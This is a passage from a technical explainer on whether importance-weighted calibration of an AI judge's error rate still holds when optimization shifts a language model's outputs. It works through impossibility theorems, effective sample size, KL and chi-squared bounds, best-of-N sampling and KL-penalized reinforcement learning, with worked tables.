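The two-worlds construction comes up in the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how to use labels from a source distribution to predict labels in a target distribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked when a learner with labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples is guaranteed to predict the target labels well.

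In the simplest construction, the examples are evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only even-numbered points. The target labels are all 1 in one possible world and all 0 in the other. Within each world, every point has a single label, so both worlds satisfy covariate shift. Whatever the learner predicts, its target error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The resulting theorems show that for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling makes the target error at least 50% with probability at least one half.

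The points can be arbitrarily close together, so that every interval on the line has nearly the same probability under source and target. Ben-David and colleagues show that the covariate shift assumption and this kind of similarity together do not guarantee successful learning. Covariate shift and a simple predictor that does well on both source and target do not guarantee it either. Similarity and a shared predictor are enough together, even without the covariate shift assumption. But whether a shared predictor exists depends partly on the target labels, so one cannot confirm this from source labels alone.

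The paper also addresses reweighting directly, describing two tasks with identical source data. Reweighting toward the target reduces the target error from 100% to almost zero in one task and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other. As first described, the second task gives the same point different labels in source and target, which violates the covariate shift assumption. The proof of the first theorem fixes this by using separate, interleaved points.

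These theorems do not directly rule out a calibrated judge, because their learner has to predict every target label while a judge can abstain. Abstention makes the allowance of 3.3 points possible. The learner can also choose its predictions after seeing the data, which the judge cannot do. Suppose the developer's procedure could overrule the judge's verdicts on tables. If it still gave a verdict on every table, it would be wrong about at least half of them in one of the two worlds, and its selective error in that world would be at least 24.4%.

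Sachdeva and colleagues prove a similar result for learning from logs, where importance weighting estimates a new policy's average reward from the old policy's recorded choices. The estimate counts the reward from actions the old policy never took as zero, so its average error is the size of that missing reward. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1 on average and a bad one earns −0.7. If −0.6 of the bad policy's reward comes from the 60% of its actions that the logs cannot contain, its estimated reward is −0.1, the same as the good policy's, even with unlimited data. They stress that this error is bias, so methods that reduce variance do not remove it.

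The choice of zero is arbitrary. In one experiment, they shifted all rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0. This shift cannot change which policy is best, but plain importance weighting learned much worse policies after it.

The weighted total for selective error has the same flaw. Each accepted output under Q should contribute E − alpha, but unreachable outputs contribute nothing. This is correct only if the judge's error rate on the accepted ones is exactly alpha, so leaving out the tables amounts to assuming that the judge is wrong about exactly 10% of those it accepts. In the example, the reachable outputs contribute −0.03. If the judge accepts every table, the tables should add −0.04 in World A and +0.36 in World B.

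### A language model gives every text some probability

A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) using a softmax, a formula that gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability. Every text therefore has a positive probability under every policy, so one might object that the missing mass is always zero.

However, developers often truncate the sampling that produces the calibration outputs. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set all other probabilities to zero, and a single excluded token makes the whole text unreachable. Suppose each token in the new policy's outputs has an independent 0.5% chance of being one that the old policy's sampler would have excluded. A 300-token text then has only a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of being reachable,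 so the missing mass is 78%. At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token, which leaves one output per prompt.

Sachdeva and colleagues created missing support in their experiments in a similar way, by setting every action probability below 0.01 to zero. A developer who computes p(x) from the full softmax will not notice the problem, because the formula gives finite weights even for texts the sampler could not have produced.

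Coverage also depends on the prompts, because x includes the prompt. If the developer collected only English prompts, P has no density on French ones, even if the softmax gives every possible response nonzero probability.

Without truncation and with the same prompts, the objection is correct about support in the strict sense. But the calibration set must actually contain some of the outputs in question. If P assigns probability b to a region of outputs, n labeled outputs drawn independently from P all miss that region with probability (1 − b)ⁿ.

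| Probability of the region under P | Chance that 500 labels all miss it | Chance that 5,000 labels all miss it | Labels needed to reduce the chance to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | almost 0% | 230 |
| 0.001 | 61% | 0.7% | about 2,300 |
| 0.0001 | 95% | 61% | about 23,000 |
| 0.000001 | 99.95% | 99.5% | about 2.3 million |

Suppose the old policy does write a table once in every 1,000 outputs. Q is now absolutely continuous with respect to P, and a table has a finite weight of 400. But 61% of calibration sets of 500 labels still contain no table, and these sets look the same in World A and World B. With delta at 0.10, a valid procedure can exceed the World B allowance for at most 10% of calibration sets. In World A, it can therefore exceed that allowance for at most 49% of sets, which is this 10% plus the 39% that contain a table. For the remaining half or so, it must reject most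 tables even though the judge is right about all of them.

A developer therefore has to consider practical support as well as strict support. Strict support includes every output with positive density, while practical support includes only the regions that a calibration set of a given size is likely to sample. Ben-David and colleagues note that giving a very small source probability to points that had none would not change what their examples demonstrate. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that, for learning under covariate shift, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even with very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. For a language model, those possible inputs are all texts. In some settings, most of the required examples can be unlabelled ones from the target.

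Sampling a region once is also far from enough to certify verdicts on it, so positive but tiny density brings problems of its own.

### Unseen outputs resemble seen ones

Long texts almost never repeat, so nearly every new output is unseen, even inside P's support. Calibration may therefore seem to always rely on similar outputs getting similar labels, with tables just a more distant case.

Ordinary calibration doesn't rely on an assumption about how the human labels of different texts are related. It works like an opinion poll, in which 500 people can represent a city because the pollster chose them at random. Even if labels varied erratically from one text to the next, the disagreement rate in a random sample from P would still estimate the rate under P. The developer has no random sample of tables, so extending a result from long arguments to tables requires an assumption about how their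 labels are related.

The usual assumption is that scores are smooth, specifically Lipschitz with constant κ, meaning that the scores of two outputs never differ by more than κ times the distance between the outputs. This assumption is used with the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. This distance can be finite even when the two supports do not overlap. If tables are close to long arguments and scores change slowly with distance, the scores for tables cannot be very different from those for long arguments.

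Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction Under General Distribution Shift*, turn this into a bound on the coverage gap, the difference between a cut-off's coverage under P and under Q:

coverage gap ≤ √(2L(κ·W_X + η·W_Y)).

L is the highest density of the calibration scores, and W_X is the Wasserstein distance between the inputs under P and under Q. W_Y measures how far the target labels differ from those the calibration relationship would give the same inputs, and η converts this difference into a difference in scores. If people label the same text the same way under P and Q, W_Y is zero and only κ·W_X remains.

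The judge's scores lie between 0 and 1, so L is at least 1. The bound therefore guarantees a coverage gap of at most 5 percentage points only if κ·W_X is at most 0.00125, so the shift can move scores by little more than a thousandth on average. By comparison, a judge with a confidence of 0.9 has a score of 0.1 if people agree with it and 0.9 if they don't, so a single changed label moves the score by 0.8.

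The developer cannot verify κ either. It has to hold for every pair of outputs, including tables, whose scores depend on human labels that nobody has collected. Calibration labels can give a lower bound on κ but not an upper bound. In the example with odd and even points, neighbouring points can have opposite labels, and κ grows as the points get closer together. Assuming smoothness with a modest κ rules out that example without evidence.

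In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, every test distribution was a mixture of the sources that supplied the calibration data, so the results provide little evidence about outputs that the calibration data do not cover. Their method combines importance weighting with training that brings the sources' score distributions closer together. On six datasets about airfoil noise, traffic and epidemics, it reduced coverage gaps to 3.2% and produced prediction sets that were on average 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method.

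In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) avoid assuming smoothness over outputs. They apply optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that Wasserstein distance comes from, to the scores themselves. The true score of an unlabelled target output is unknown, but it must lie between the lowest and highest scores that the possible labels would give. For a judge with two verdicts, the true score is the lowest if people agree with the judge and the highest if they disagree. For tables, the two limits are therefore World A and World B. These limits are valid without further assumptions, but they are far apart when the judge is confident.

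Correia and Louizos also try a narrower pair of limits, one based on the scores of labels drawn from the model's probabilities and the other on the scores of labels drawn uniformly. They acknowledge that the true scores can fall outside these limits, although in the experiments the scores usually fell between them. With either pair, they choose calibration weights that minimize a bound on the coverage gap averaged over all values of alpha, which does not guarantee coverage at the one alpha the developer has chosen.

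The tests used ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially corrupted photos, with a target coverage of 90%. These are the averages for the most severe corruption, with no change in how common each label was.

| Method | Coverage | Average number of labels in the set |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.8% | 3 |
| Estimated importance weights | 48.2% | 29 |
| Lowest and highest scores | 74.7% | 151 |
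| Randomly drawn labels | 84.0% | 266 |

The new methods recovered much of the lost coverage where estimated importance weights recovered little. Of the two versions, the one with the weaker theoretical basis did better, but neither reached the target coverage. Correia and Louizos warn that their weights can give worse coverage than no correction when there is little or no shift.

A developer might instead compare outputs by a few features, such as length and topic, chosen so that P and Q overlap. That overlap can come from discarding what makes the new outputs different. If length is the only feature, tables may be indistinguishable from long arguments, and the missing mass appears to be zero. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) criticizes earlier theory for ignoring the information that such a transformation can lose, and proposes a bound that accounts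 for both this loss and how much of the target's support the source covers.

The developer could also fit a model to the labelled outputs and use it to predict the missing labels. When Sachdeva and colleagues gave such a model fewer and fewer input features, policies learned with its predictions became substantially worse, while a method that did not use a prediction model was unaffected. They warn that the bias from a poor prediction model is unknown and that estimators that use such a model have no mechanism to guard against it. The developer could measure the bias by having people label a random sample of tables, but that sample would itself be calibration data for tables.

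## Outputs with little calibration density

Suppose instead that the old policy writes one table in every 10,000 outputs, and that tables still make up 40% of the new policy's outputs. The weighted guarantee then applies, with a weight of 0.40/0.0001 = 4,000 for each table and about 0.6 for every other output. Although these weights are exact, they are almost useless with 500 labels.

### One label outweighs the other 499

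About 95% of calibration sets of this size contain no table, which is a separate problem. When a set contains exactly one table among its 500 labels, the weights sum to about 4,299 (499 × 0.6 + 4,000). The table contributes 93% of that total, although tables make up only 40% of Q.

Every estimate from this set now depends on one human label. Suppose the judge accepts all 500 outputs and disagrees with people on 20 of the 499 ordinary ones. The weighted selective error is then 0.3% if the judge agrees with the rater about the table and 93% if it disagrees. Weighted conformal prediction has the same weakness. For a new short answer, the 90% cut-off is the table's score, because all the other shares total only 7%.

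The effective sample size (ESS) of this set is 4,299² / (499 × 0.6² + 4,000²), or about 1.2. The developer has only this one set, but the weighted average would still be correct if averaged over all possible calibration sets, because the many sets without a table give tables too little weight and the few with one give them far too much, and these errors offset each other.

### Where the effective sample size comes from

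Let h be 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement. Assume that the labels are independent, that h has the same variance σ² for each of them, and that the weights are fixed. The weighted average Σw·h / Σw then has variance

σ² · Σw² / (Σw)².

A plain average of k labels has variance σ²/k. The weighted average has the same variance when k = (Σw)² / Σw², which is the effective sample size (ESS). The ESS equals n when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when one weight is much larger than all the others combined.

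For a large calibration set, the ESS can be predicted from P and Q alone. Writing each sum as n times an average gives

ESS = n · (average of w)² / (average of w²).

As n grows, the average of w approaches 1 and the average of w² approaches E_P[w²]. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the variance of the weights under P, which equals E_P[w²] − 1. Therefore

ESS ≈ n / (1 + χ²).

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) prove in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* that ESS/n converges to this value whenever E_P[w²] is finite.

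The identity behind importance weighting also gives E_P[w²] = E_Q[w], so 1 + χ² is the average weight of outputs drawn from Q. In the mild shift, 10% of these outputs had a weight of 0.2 and 90% had a weight of 1.8, so the average is 1.64, and 500/1.64 gives the 305 labels found earlier. With rare tables, the average is 0.4 × 4,000 + 0.6 × 0.6, or about 1,600, and the formula gives 500 labels an ESS of only 0.3. No actual set can have an ESS below 1, so a prediction this low means that the most important outputs will usually be missing from the set. The developer would need about 160,000 labels for an ESS of 100.

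### Small shifts in many features

A rare category is not necessary for this to happen. Suppose that a single numerical feature of the outputs follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under P, and that optimization moves its mean to m. (Here m is a shift in the mean, not the missing mass.) Both curves are positive everywhere, so P covers all of Q. The weight is w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and averaging its square under P gives

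E_P[w²] = exp(−m²) · E_P[exp(2mx)] = exp(−m²) · exp(2m²) = exp(m²).

The ESS is therefore about n · exp(−m²).

| Shift m, in standard deviations | Share of P beyond the mean of Q | Predicted ESS of 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 389 |
| 1 | 16% | 184 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 53 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 9 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.06 |

At m = 2, half of Q lies above 2, but only about 11 of the 500 calibration outputs do. The labels for those few outputs have to represent half of the new policy's outputs.

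If d independent features each shift by c standard deviations, their weights multiply and the effective sample size (ESS) of n labels becomes n · exp(−d·c²). A shift of 0.2 standard deviations in one feature reduces the ESS of 500 labels to 480, which hardly matters. The same shift in each of 100 features reduces it to 9, even though no single feature looks unusual.

Maia Polo and Vicente also prove that adding a feature never raises the predicted ESS. In one simulation, they trained decision trees on a million points with exact weights to predict a quantity that depended on only one feature. Adding irrelevant but shifted features still made the predictions worse. In tests on ten real datasets, first selecting a few informative features often gave better predictions than using all the features with the true weights. The low ESS therefore seems to have done more harm than errors in the weights.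 But Maia Polo and Vicente acknowledge that using fewer features can discard useful information and break the covariate shift assumption.

### How many labels the KL divergence requires

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P, in nats, is the average of ln w over outputs drawn from Q. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, show that under a certain condition, importance sampling needs about exp(KL) samples.

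If nearly all of Q's outputs have a log-weight close to the KL divergence, L, each of those outputs is about exp(L) times as probable under Q as under P. Together they have a probability of nearly 1 under Q and therefore about exp(−L) under P, so it takes about exp(L) draws from P to get one of them.

The theorem makes this precise. For a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a disagreement, a weighted average over n = exp(L + t) samples has an average absolute error of at most

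exp(−t/4) + 2 · √Pr_Q(log w > L + t/2).

With only exp(L − t) samples, the weights usually average much less than 1, their expected value, provided that few of Q's outputs have log-weights below L − t/2. Rescaling the weights doesn't help. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a quantity that is almost always 0 under Q but whose rescaled estimate is almost always 1. Similarly, a judge could agree with people about all the low-weight outputs and disagree about the high-weight outputs that make up nearly all of Q, yet show perfect agreement on most calibration sets of this size.

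Both halves of the theorem are informative only if log-weights under Q cluster around L. If their typical spread is s, the required sample size lies roughly between exp(L − s) and exp(L + s), though the exponents may be off by a few multiples of s. The log-weights do not cluster in the rare-table example, where tables have a log-weight of 8.3, all other outputs have −0.5, and nothing lies near the average of 3.0. The estimate exp(3.0) gives about 20 labels, but even 500 labels usually include no table.

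Where the condition holds, exp(KL) can be much smaller than 1 + χ². Chatterjee and Diaconis compare the two for repeated coin tosses. If a coin lands heads 50% of the time under P and 70% under Q, their formulas for 100 tosses give about 3,700 samples under the KL criterion and about 2.8 million under the variance criterion. Rare samples with enormous weights make the variance this large, but most calibration sets do not contain them. Most sets can therefore give a good estimate well before the variance becomes small.

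Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derives minimum sample sizes from both the χ² and KL divergences. The two differ most when Q is wider than P. If P is a standard normal distribution and Q has twice its variance, χ² is infinite but the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. But Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, found that both criteria gave the same growth in sample size, up to constants, for the rare-event probabilities they were estimating.

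One of Sanz-Alonso's figures shows how hard χ² is to measure by sampling. For a bell curve shifted by m = 3.5 standard deviations, the paper estimates χ² from 100 million simulated draws and reports a minimum of about 10,000 samples. The exact formula, exp(m²), leads to a minimum of about 170,000. If the draws came from P, this shortfall is expected, because the largest contributions to E_P[w²] come from values around 7, and only about one draw in a trillion exceeds 7.

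### A text's weight is a product over its tokens

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. The text's weight is therefore a product of one ratio per token, and its log-weight is a sum. The KL divergence between two policies is the sum of each position's average contribution, even if the tokens depend on one another.

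Suppose the log-ratio averages 0.05 per token under the new policy, which means the new policy typically gives its own tokens a probability about 5% higher than the old policy does. Over 200 tokens, the KL divergence is 10 nats, and exp(10) is about 22,000.

| Length in tokens | exp(KL) at 0.01 nats per token | exp(KL) at 0.05 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 12 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
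| 500 | 150 | 72 billion |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |

How far an optimized policy actually moves per token is an empirical question, but small differences matter greatly at these lengths.

The figure of 22,000 is only a rough guide. If log-weights under Q are roughly normal, their variance must be twice their mean, because the average of 1/w under Q is 1. A mean of 10 therefore implies a standard deviation of about 4.5, and the requirement ranges from about 250 samples at one standard deviation below the mean to about two million at one above. Even so, 500 labels are probably too few, because at least 85% of calibration sets of that size contain no output with a weight above 3,300, while about two thirds of the new policy's outputs have weights above that. For longer texts, the mean log-weight grows in proportion to length but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of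 length, so the estimate's relative error on the logarithmic scale shrinks.

The chi-squared divergence also compounds across tokens. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that if the token ratios are independent, 1 + χ² for the whole text is the product of 1 + χ² for each token. If χ² is 0.01 per token, 500 labels have an effective sample size of about 68 for texts of 200 tokens and 3.5 for texts of 500 tokens.

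The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when developers update a model using texts written by an earlier version of it. *VESPO* (2026) describes plain importance sampling as impractical because the variance of the weights grows exponentially with text length. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) recommends monitoring the effective sample size (ESS) because a few texts can dominate an update. Common remedies cap extreme weights or replace the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean, but both introduce bias. Training can tolerate some bias if the model still improves, but a guarantee computed with altered weights applies to a distribution other than Q unless the developer accounts for the difference.

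Zhang and colleagues propose a correction without this bias. For each token's part of the update, they multiply the ratios only up to that token, because later tokens add variance but no relevant information. A judge cannot use this shortcut, because its verdict depends on the complete text.

### Bounded weights become a stronger assumption

The bound B that rejection sampling and weighted learn-then-test rely on also grows with the KL divergence. If every log-weight is at most log B, then so is their average, which is the KL divergence, so B must be at least exp(KL). With a KL divergence of 10 nats, B is at least 22,000, and rejection sampling would keep an average of at most about 0.02 labels out of 500.

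*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies the equivalent assumption in causal inference, where researchers compare treated and untreated people who differ in many recorded characteristics. Keeping the weights within a fixed range limits the total KL divergence between the two groups, however many characteristics there are, so the limit on the average contribution of each is inversely proportional to their number. If the weights lie between 1/9 and 9, the total limit is about 1.76 nats, or less than 0.009 nats per token on average for a 200-token text.

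If all the weights lie within this range, no classifier given equal numbers of outputs from P and Q can identify the source of more than 90% of them. If a developer's classifier reliably does better, some weights must lie outside the range. For bell curves with different means, no finite range contains all the weights, because they grow without limit in the tails even if the shift is tiny.

Length alone does not cause the problem. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if two distributions differ only through a simple summary, overlap in that summary is enough. This was the case in the mild shift, where a long argument had a weight of 1.8 whether it had 200 tokens or 2,000. Sanz-Alonso notes that high-dimensional distributions tend to be far apart but need not be.

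### A limit on every threshold rule

A better procedure might conceivably avoid the cost of a high χ². Pournaderi proves a lower bound that applies to any threshold rule, meaning any method that uses the calibration labels and exact weights to choose one cut-off for all new outputs. For some relationship between outputs and scores, coverage misses its target of 1 − alpha by at least

(1 / (4√2)) · √((1 + χ²) · alpha · (1 − alpha) / n)

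in at least a quarter of calibration sets. The square root is the ordinary sampling error for a rate of alpha measured on n/(1 + χ²) labels. The ESS therefore reappears here as a limit on what the data can support, and not just as an approximation for one estimator.

A rule that guarantees coverage with 90% confidence must be conservative. At alpha = 0.10, for some such relationship, its coverage exceeds the target in 40% of calibration sets by at least 0.3 percentage points if 500 labels have an effective sample size of 305, and by at least about 1.8 points if they have an effective sample size of 9. Actual methods usually exceed the target by more than these minimums.

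The bound applies to prediction sets, not directly to selective error, and it requires n to be at least B² / (4 · alpha · (1 + χ²)), which is about 25,000 labels for the rare tables. With 500 labels, the theorem does not apply, but the two-worlds argument does, because 95% of calibration sets of that size contain no table.

### When heavily weighted outputs do little harm

Pournaderi's upper bound for the weighted cut-off is less pessimistic than one based on B. The only errors that matter are on outputs whose true label falls outside the prediction set, and these outputs make up only about alpha of Q. In the worst case, they are the outputs with the highest weights. The bound therefore depends mainly on the average weight over the fraction alpha of Q where weights are highest. The effective number of labels is about n divided by this average, and the maximum weight affects only terms that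 shrink faster as n grows.

Pournaderi shows in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) that the maximum does not affect the large-sample limit. The error of the weighted score distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if and only if χ² is finite. If χ² is infinite, quadrupling the number of labels does not halve the error.

The following figures show the difference for 500 labels, alpha = 0.10 and a group of outputs that makes up 0.01% of P.

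| Group's share of Q | Weight | n / (1 + χ²) | n / tail average | n / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 252 | 46 | 5 |
| 5% | 500 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% (the tables) | 4,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the group makes up 1% of Q, the tail average includes many ordinary weights along with the group's, and the labels remain useful. Even if every prediction set for the group missed the human label, this would add only one percentage point to the overall miss rate, and alpha allows ten. If the group instead makes up 40% of Q, the highest-weighted tenth consists entirely of tables, so the tail average equals the maximum.

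At 5%, the group is smaller than alpha, but the tail average is still 250. Clipping can work in this case. Pournaderi caps the weights and subtracts from alpha the largest error that the cap could leave uncounted. Capping the group's weight near 1 leaves at most about 5 percentage points uncounted, so about 5 remain for everything else, and the 500 weights become nearly equal. The same cap on the tables could leave nearly 40 points uncounted, which is more than the 10 points in alpha.

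The group's effect on selective error depends on its share of accepted outputs. If the judge accepts half of all outputs but accepts the entire group, a group with 5% of Q makes up 10% of accepted outputs, and errors on it can use up the whole error limit. Where clipping does work, the guarantee holds even if the judge is wrong about every output in the group.

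## How optimization moves outputs away from the calibration data

The examples with tables assumed that a new policy produces outputs that the old one rarely or never produced. Whether this happens in practice depends on the optimization method and how far the developer optimizes. For two common methods, best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, theory gives exact importance weights if the calibration outputs come from the starting model.

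### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N outputs for each prompt, scores them with a reward model (a model that predicts human ratings) or with the judge itself, and keeps the one with the highest score. This changes the policy without changing the model that generates the outputs, because the policy's outputs are now only the selected ones.

Let F be an output's score rank, meaning the share of the starting model's outputs for the same prompt that score lower. An output wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability F^(N−1). It could have come up in any of the N draws, so its density under the new policy is N·F^(N−1) times its density under the old one:

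w = N·F^(N−1).

At N = 16, the median output has a weight of about 0.0005, an output at the 90th percentile has a weight of 3.3, and only the top 17% of outputs have weights above 1. Since F is at most 1, no weight exceeds N, so the bound B that rejection sampling requires is N. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves this formula for the weights and proves that the best-of-N policy is absolutely continuous with respect to the starting model, so there is no missing mass. The developer can estimate F by drawing and scoring more outputs for each prompt, which takes computing time but no human labels.

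Under P, F is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average squared weight is the integral of N²·u^(2N−2) from 0 to 1, or N²/(2N − 1). Dividing n by this average gives the effective sample size of n labels, about n(2N − 1)/N². *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses similar integrals to derive a chi-squared divergence of (N − 1)²/(2N − 1) and a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N.

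| N | KL divergence in nats | ESS of 500 labels | Labels left after rejection sampling | Share of old outputs that supplies half the winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 219 | 125 | 16% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 61 | 31 | 4.2% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 16 | 8 | 1.1% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.3% |

Under best-of-16 sampling, half of the new policy's outputs come from a region that contains about 21 of the 500 calibration labels. Under best-of-256, the corresponding region contains one or two. Best-of-N therefore does move outputs to where calibration data are thin, but how thin depends on N. Best-of-4 is a moderate shift that importance weighting can handle.

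The shift is larger for a judge that compares two answers. If both are best-of-16 outputs, the weight of the pair is the product of two weights and can reach 256. The ESS of 500 labelled pairs is then about 7, compared with 61 for single outputs. Repeated optimization has a similar effect. If the developer trains the model to imitate its own best-of-16 outputs perfectly and then applies best-of-16 again with the same scores, the result is the same as best-of-256 from the original model.

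The formula assumes many possible outputs with no tied scores. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) points out that when outputs are discrete, the true KL divergence can level off below the formula's value. If a model picks evenly among ten possible answers, no answer can have a weight above 10, however large N becomes. This matters for short answers but much less for long texts.

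Other methods are unlikely to match best-of-16's improvement with a smaller shift. The best of 16 draws outscores a single new draw from the starting model with probability 16/17, or 94%. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that, at any given KL divergence, the best possible policy improves on best-of-N's win rate by less than one percentage point. A policy that wins 94% of comparisons by the same score must therefore have moved roughly 1.8 nats or more from the starting model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found in experiments that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar improvement.

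### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers often subtract a penalty, so that training maximizes

average reward − β · KL(new policy from starting model).

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, restate the known solution. Let r be an output's reward, and let Z be the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's outputs for the same prompt. Consider the policy that multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β)/Z. For any other policy, the objective equals β·log Z minus β times that policy's KL divergence from this one. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the two policies are the same. The weight at the optimum is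 therefore

w = exp(r/β)/Z,

a form known as an exponential tilt. Best-of-N has this form too, because F^(N−1) equals exp((N − 1)·log F), so it is a tilt toward outputs with a high log F.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, a setting that Chen and colleagues used, the weights of two outputs for the same prompt can differ by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. A ratio that large can arise because good outputs have very large weights or because bad outputs have weights near zero. The size of the largest weight depends on Z, and therefore on how often the starting model already earned high rewards.

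| Rewards of the starting model's outputs | Largest weight | ESS of 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the 30% that are correct, otherwise 0 | 3.3 | 150 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 20 | 50 |
| Bell curve around 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | about 3,000 | 9 |
| 1 for the 1% that are correct, otherwise 0 | 100 | 5 |
| 1 for the 0.01% that are correct, otherwise 0 | about 10,000 | 0.05 |

All five rows use the same penalty and the same reward range. In the first row, training removes the wrong answers and leaves the right ones in their original proportions. If the starting model is correct with probability c, each correct answer gets a weight of about 1/c, and the ESS is about n·c. Across prompts, the ESS is about n divided by the average of 1/c, so hard prompts lower it the most. If the model was correct half the time on half of the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, the average is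 51 and the 500 labels have an ESS of about 10. Optimization is most useful on hard prompts, where the calibration set also has the fewest correct answers.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that discarding wrong answers in this way produces the policy with the smallest KL divergence among all policies that are always correct. For a single prompt this divergence is log(1/c), or 1.2 nats when c is 30%. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent, even without a KL penalty.

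These formulas describe the end of an ideal training run. A real run stops earlier, and an update that improves one kind of answer can change the style of all the others, which increases the divergence without raising the reward. A trained model's largest importance weight has no simple limit unless the developer imposes one, as Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) do in *Conformal Policy Control*.

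### Calibration outputs from other models

Both formulas compare the new policy with its starting model, but calibration sets often contain outputs from other models, such as competitors' systems or older releases. The weight then has two factors:

w = (new policy / starting model) × (starting model / P).

Only the first factor comes from optimization. The second is bounded if the starting model wrote a known share of the calibration outputs. For example, if ten models contributed equally, P gives every output at least a tenth of the starting model's density, so the second factor is at most 10. For best-of-16, this raises the largest possible weight from 16 to 160. In the worst case, the other nine models' outputs have weights near zero, which leaves only 50 of 500 labels useful, with an ESS of about 6.

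If the starting model wrote none of the calibration outputs, neither formula limits the second factor. Two models trained differently can differ modestly at every token, and the earlier arithmetic on text length then applies even before any optimization.

### How far trained models move

The best evidence for small shifts comes from comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Shenfeld and colleagues trained many versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, on math problems, science questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. On the science questions, the versions trained with reinforcement learning matched the accuracy of the fine-tuned ones with a significantly smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

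An experiment tested why by comparing four training methods. Two used answers that the model wrote during training, and two used answers from elsewhere. Within each pair, one method also penalized wrong answers. The source of the answers mattered, but the penalty made little difference. A model that learns from its own outputs can only reinforce answers it already gives with noticeable probability, whereas training on answers from elsewhere can make any answer more likely.

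Chen and colleagues obtained related results with models of up to eight billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic game raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy on that game by 60 percentage points and its average accuracy on other tasks by half a point. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on the game by only 26 points and lowered average accuracy on other tasks by 36 points. This suggests that reinforcement learning can leave a model's behavior outside the training task largely intact, although two models with equal accuracy can still write very different texts. On the game itself, a 60-point gain requires a KL divergence of at least 0.8 nats from the starting model, whatever its initial accuracy. That minimum is small for importance weighting, so a large gain in accuracy does not by itself imply a shift too large for importance weighting to correct.

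However, a small reported divergence is not always reassuring. The main measure in *RL's Razor* averages the log-ratio over the starting model's outputs instead of the new policy's, so it gives little weight to new outputs, which are the ones that cause trouble for the judge. In the earlier example of rare tables, this measure is only about 0.5 nats, compared with 3.0 nats for the average over the new policy's outputs.

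Training systems also use weights to correct for texts written by an older copy of the model. *PipelineRL* (2025) notes that this copy and the current one can also differ because of rounding or because different software generates the texts and trains on them. A developer who computes weights for a calibration set has the same problem, since the probabilities should come from the software that produced the outputs.

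*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the weights of single tokens as a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, moved away from the copy that had written its training texts. At step 10, the effective sample size (ESS) matched what a bell curve of log-ratios would give. At step 11, the average log-ratio was −0.15 nats per token. A bell curve with that average would have put the ESS at 74% of the number of tokens, but it fell below half. By step 40, the probabilities of most tokens had hardly changed, while those of a few had changed a great deal. 11% of tokens had become less than half as probable, compared with the 28% that a bell curve predicts.

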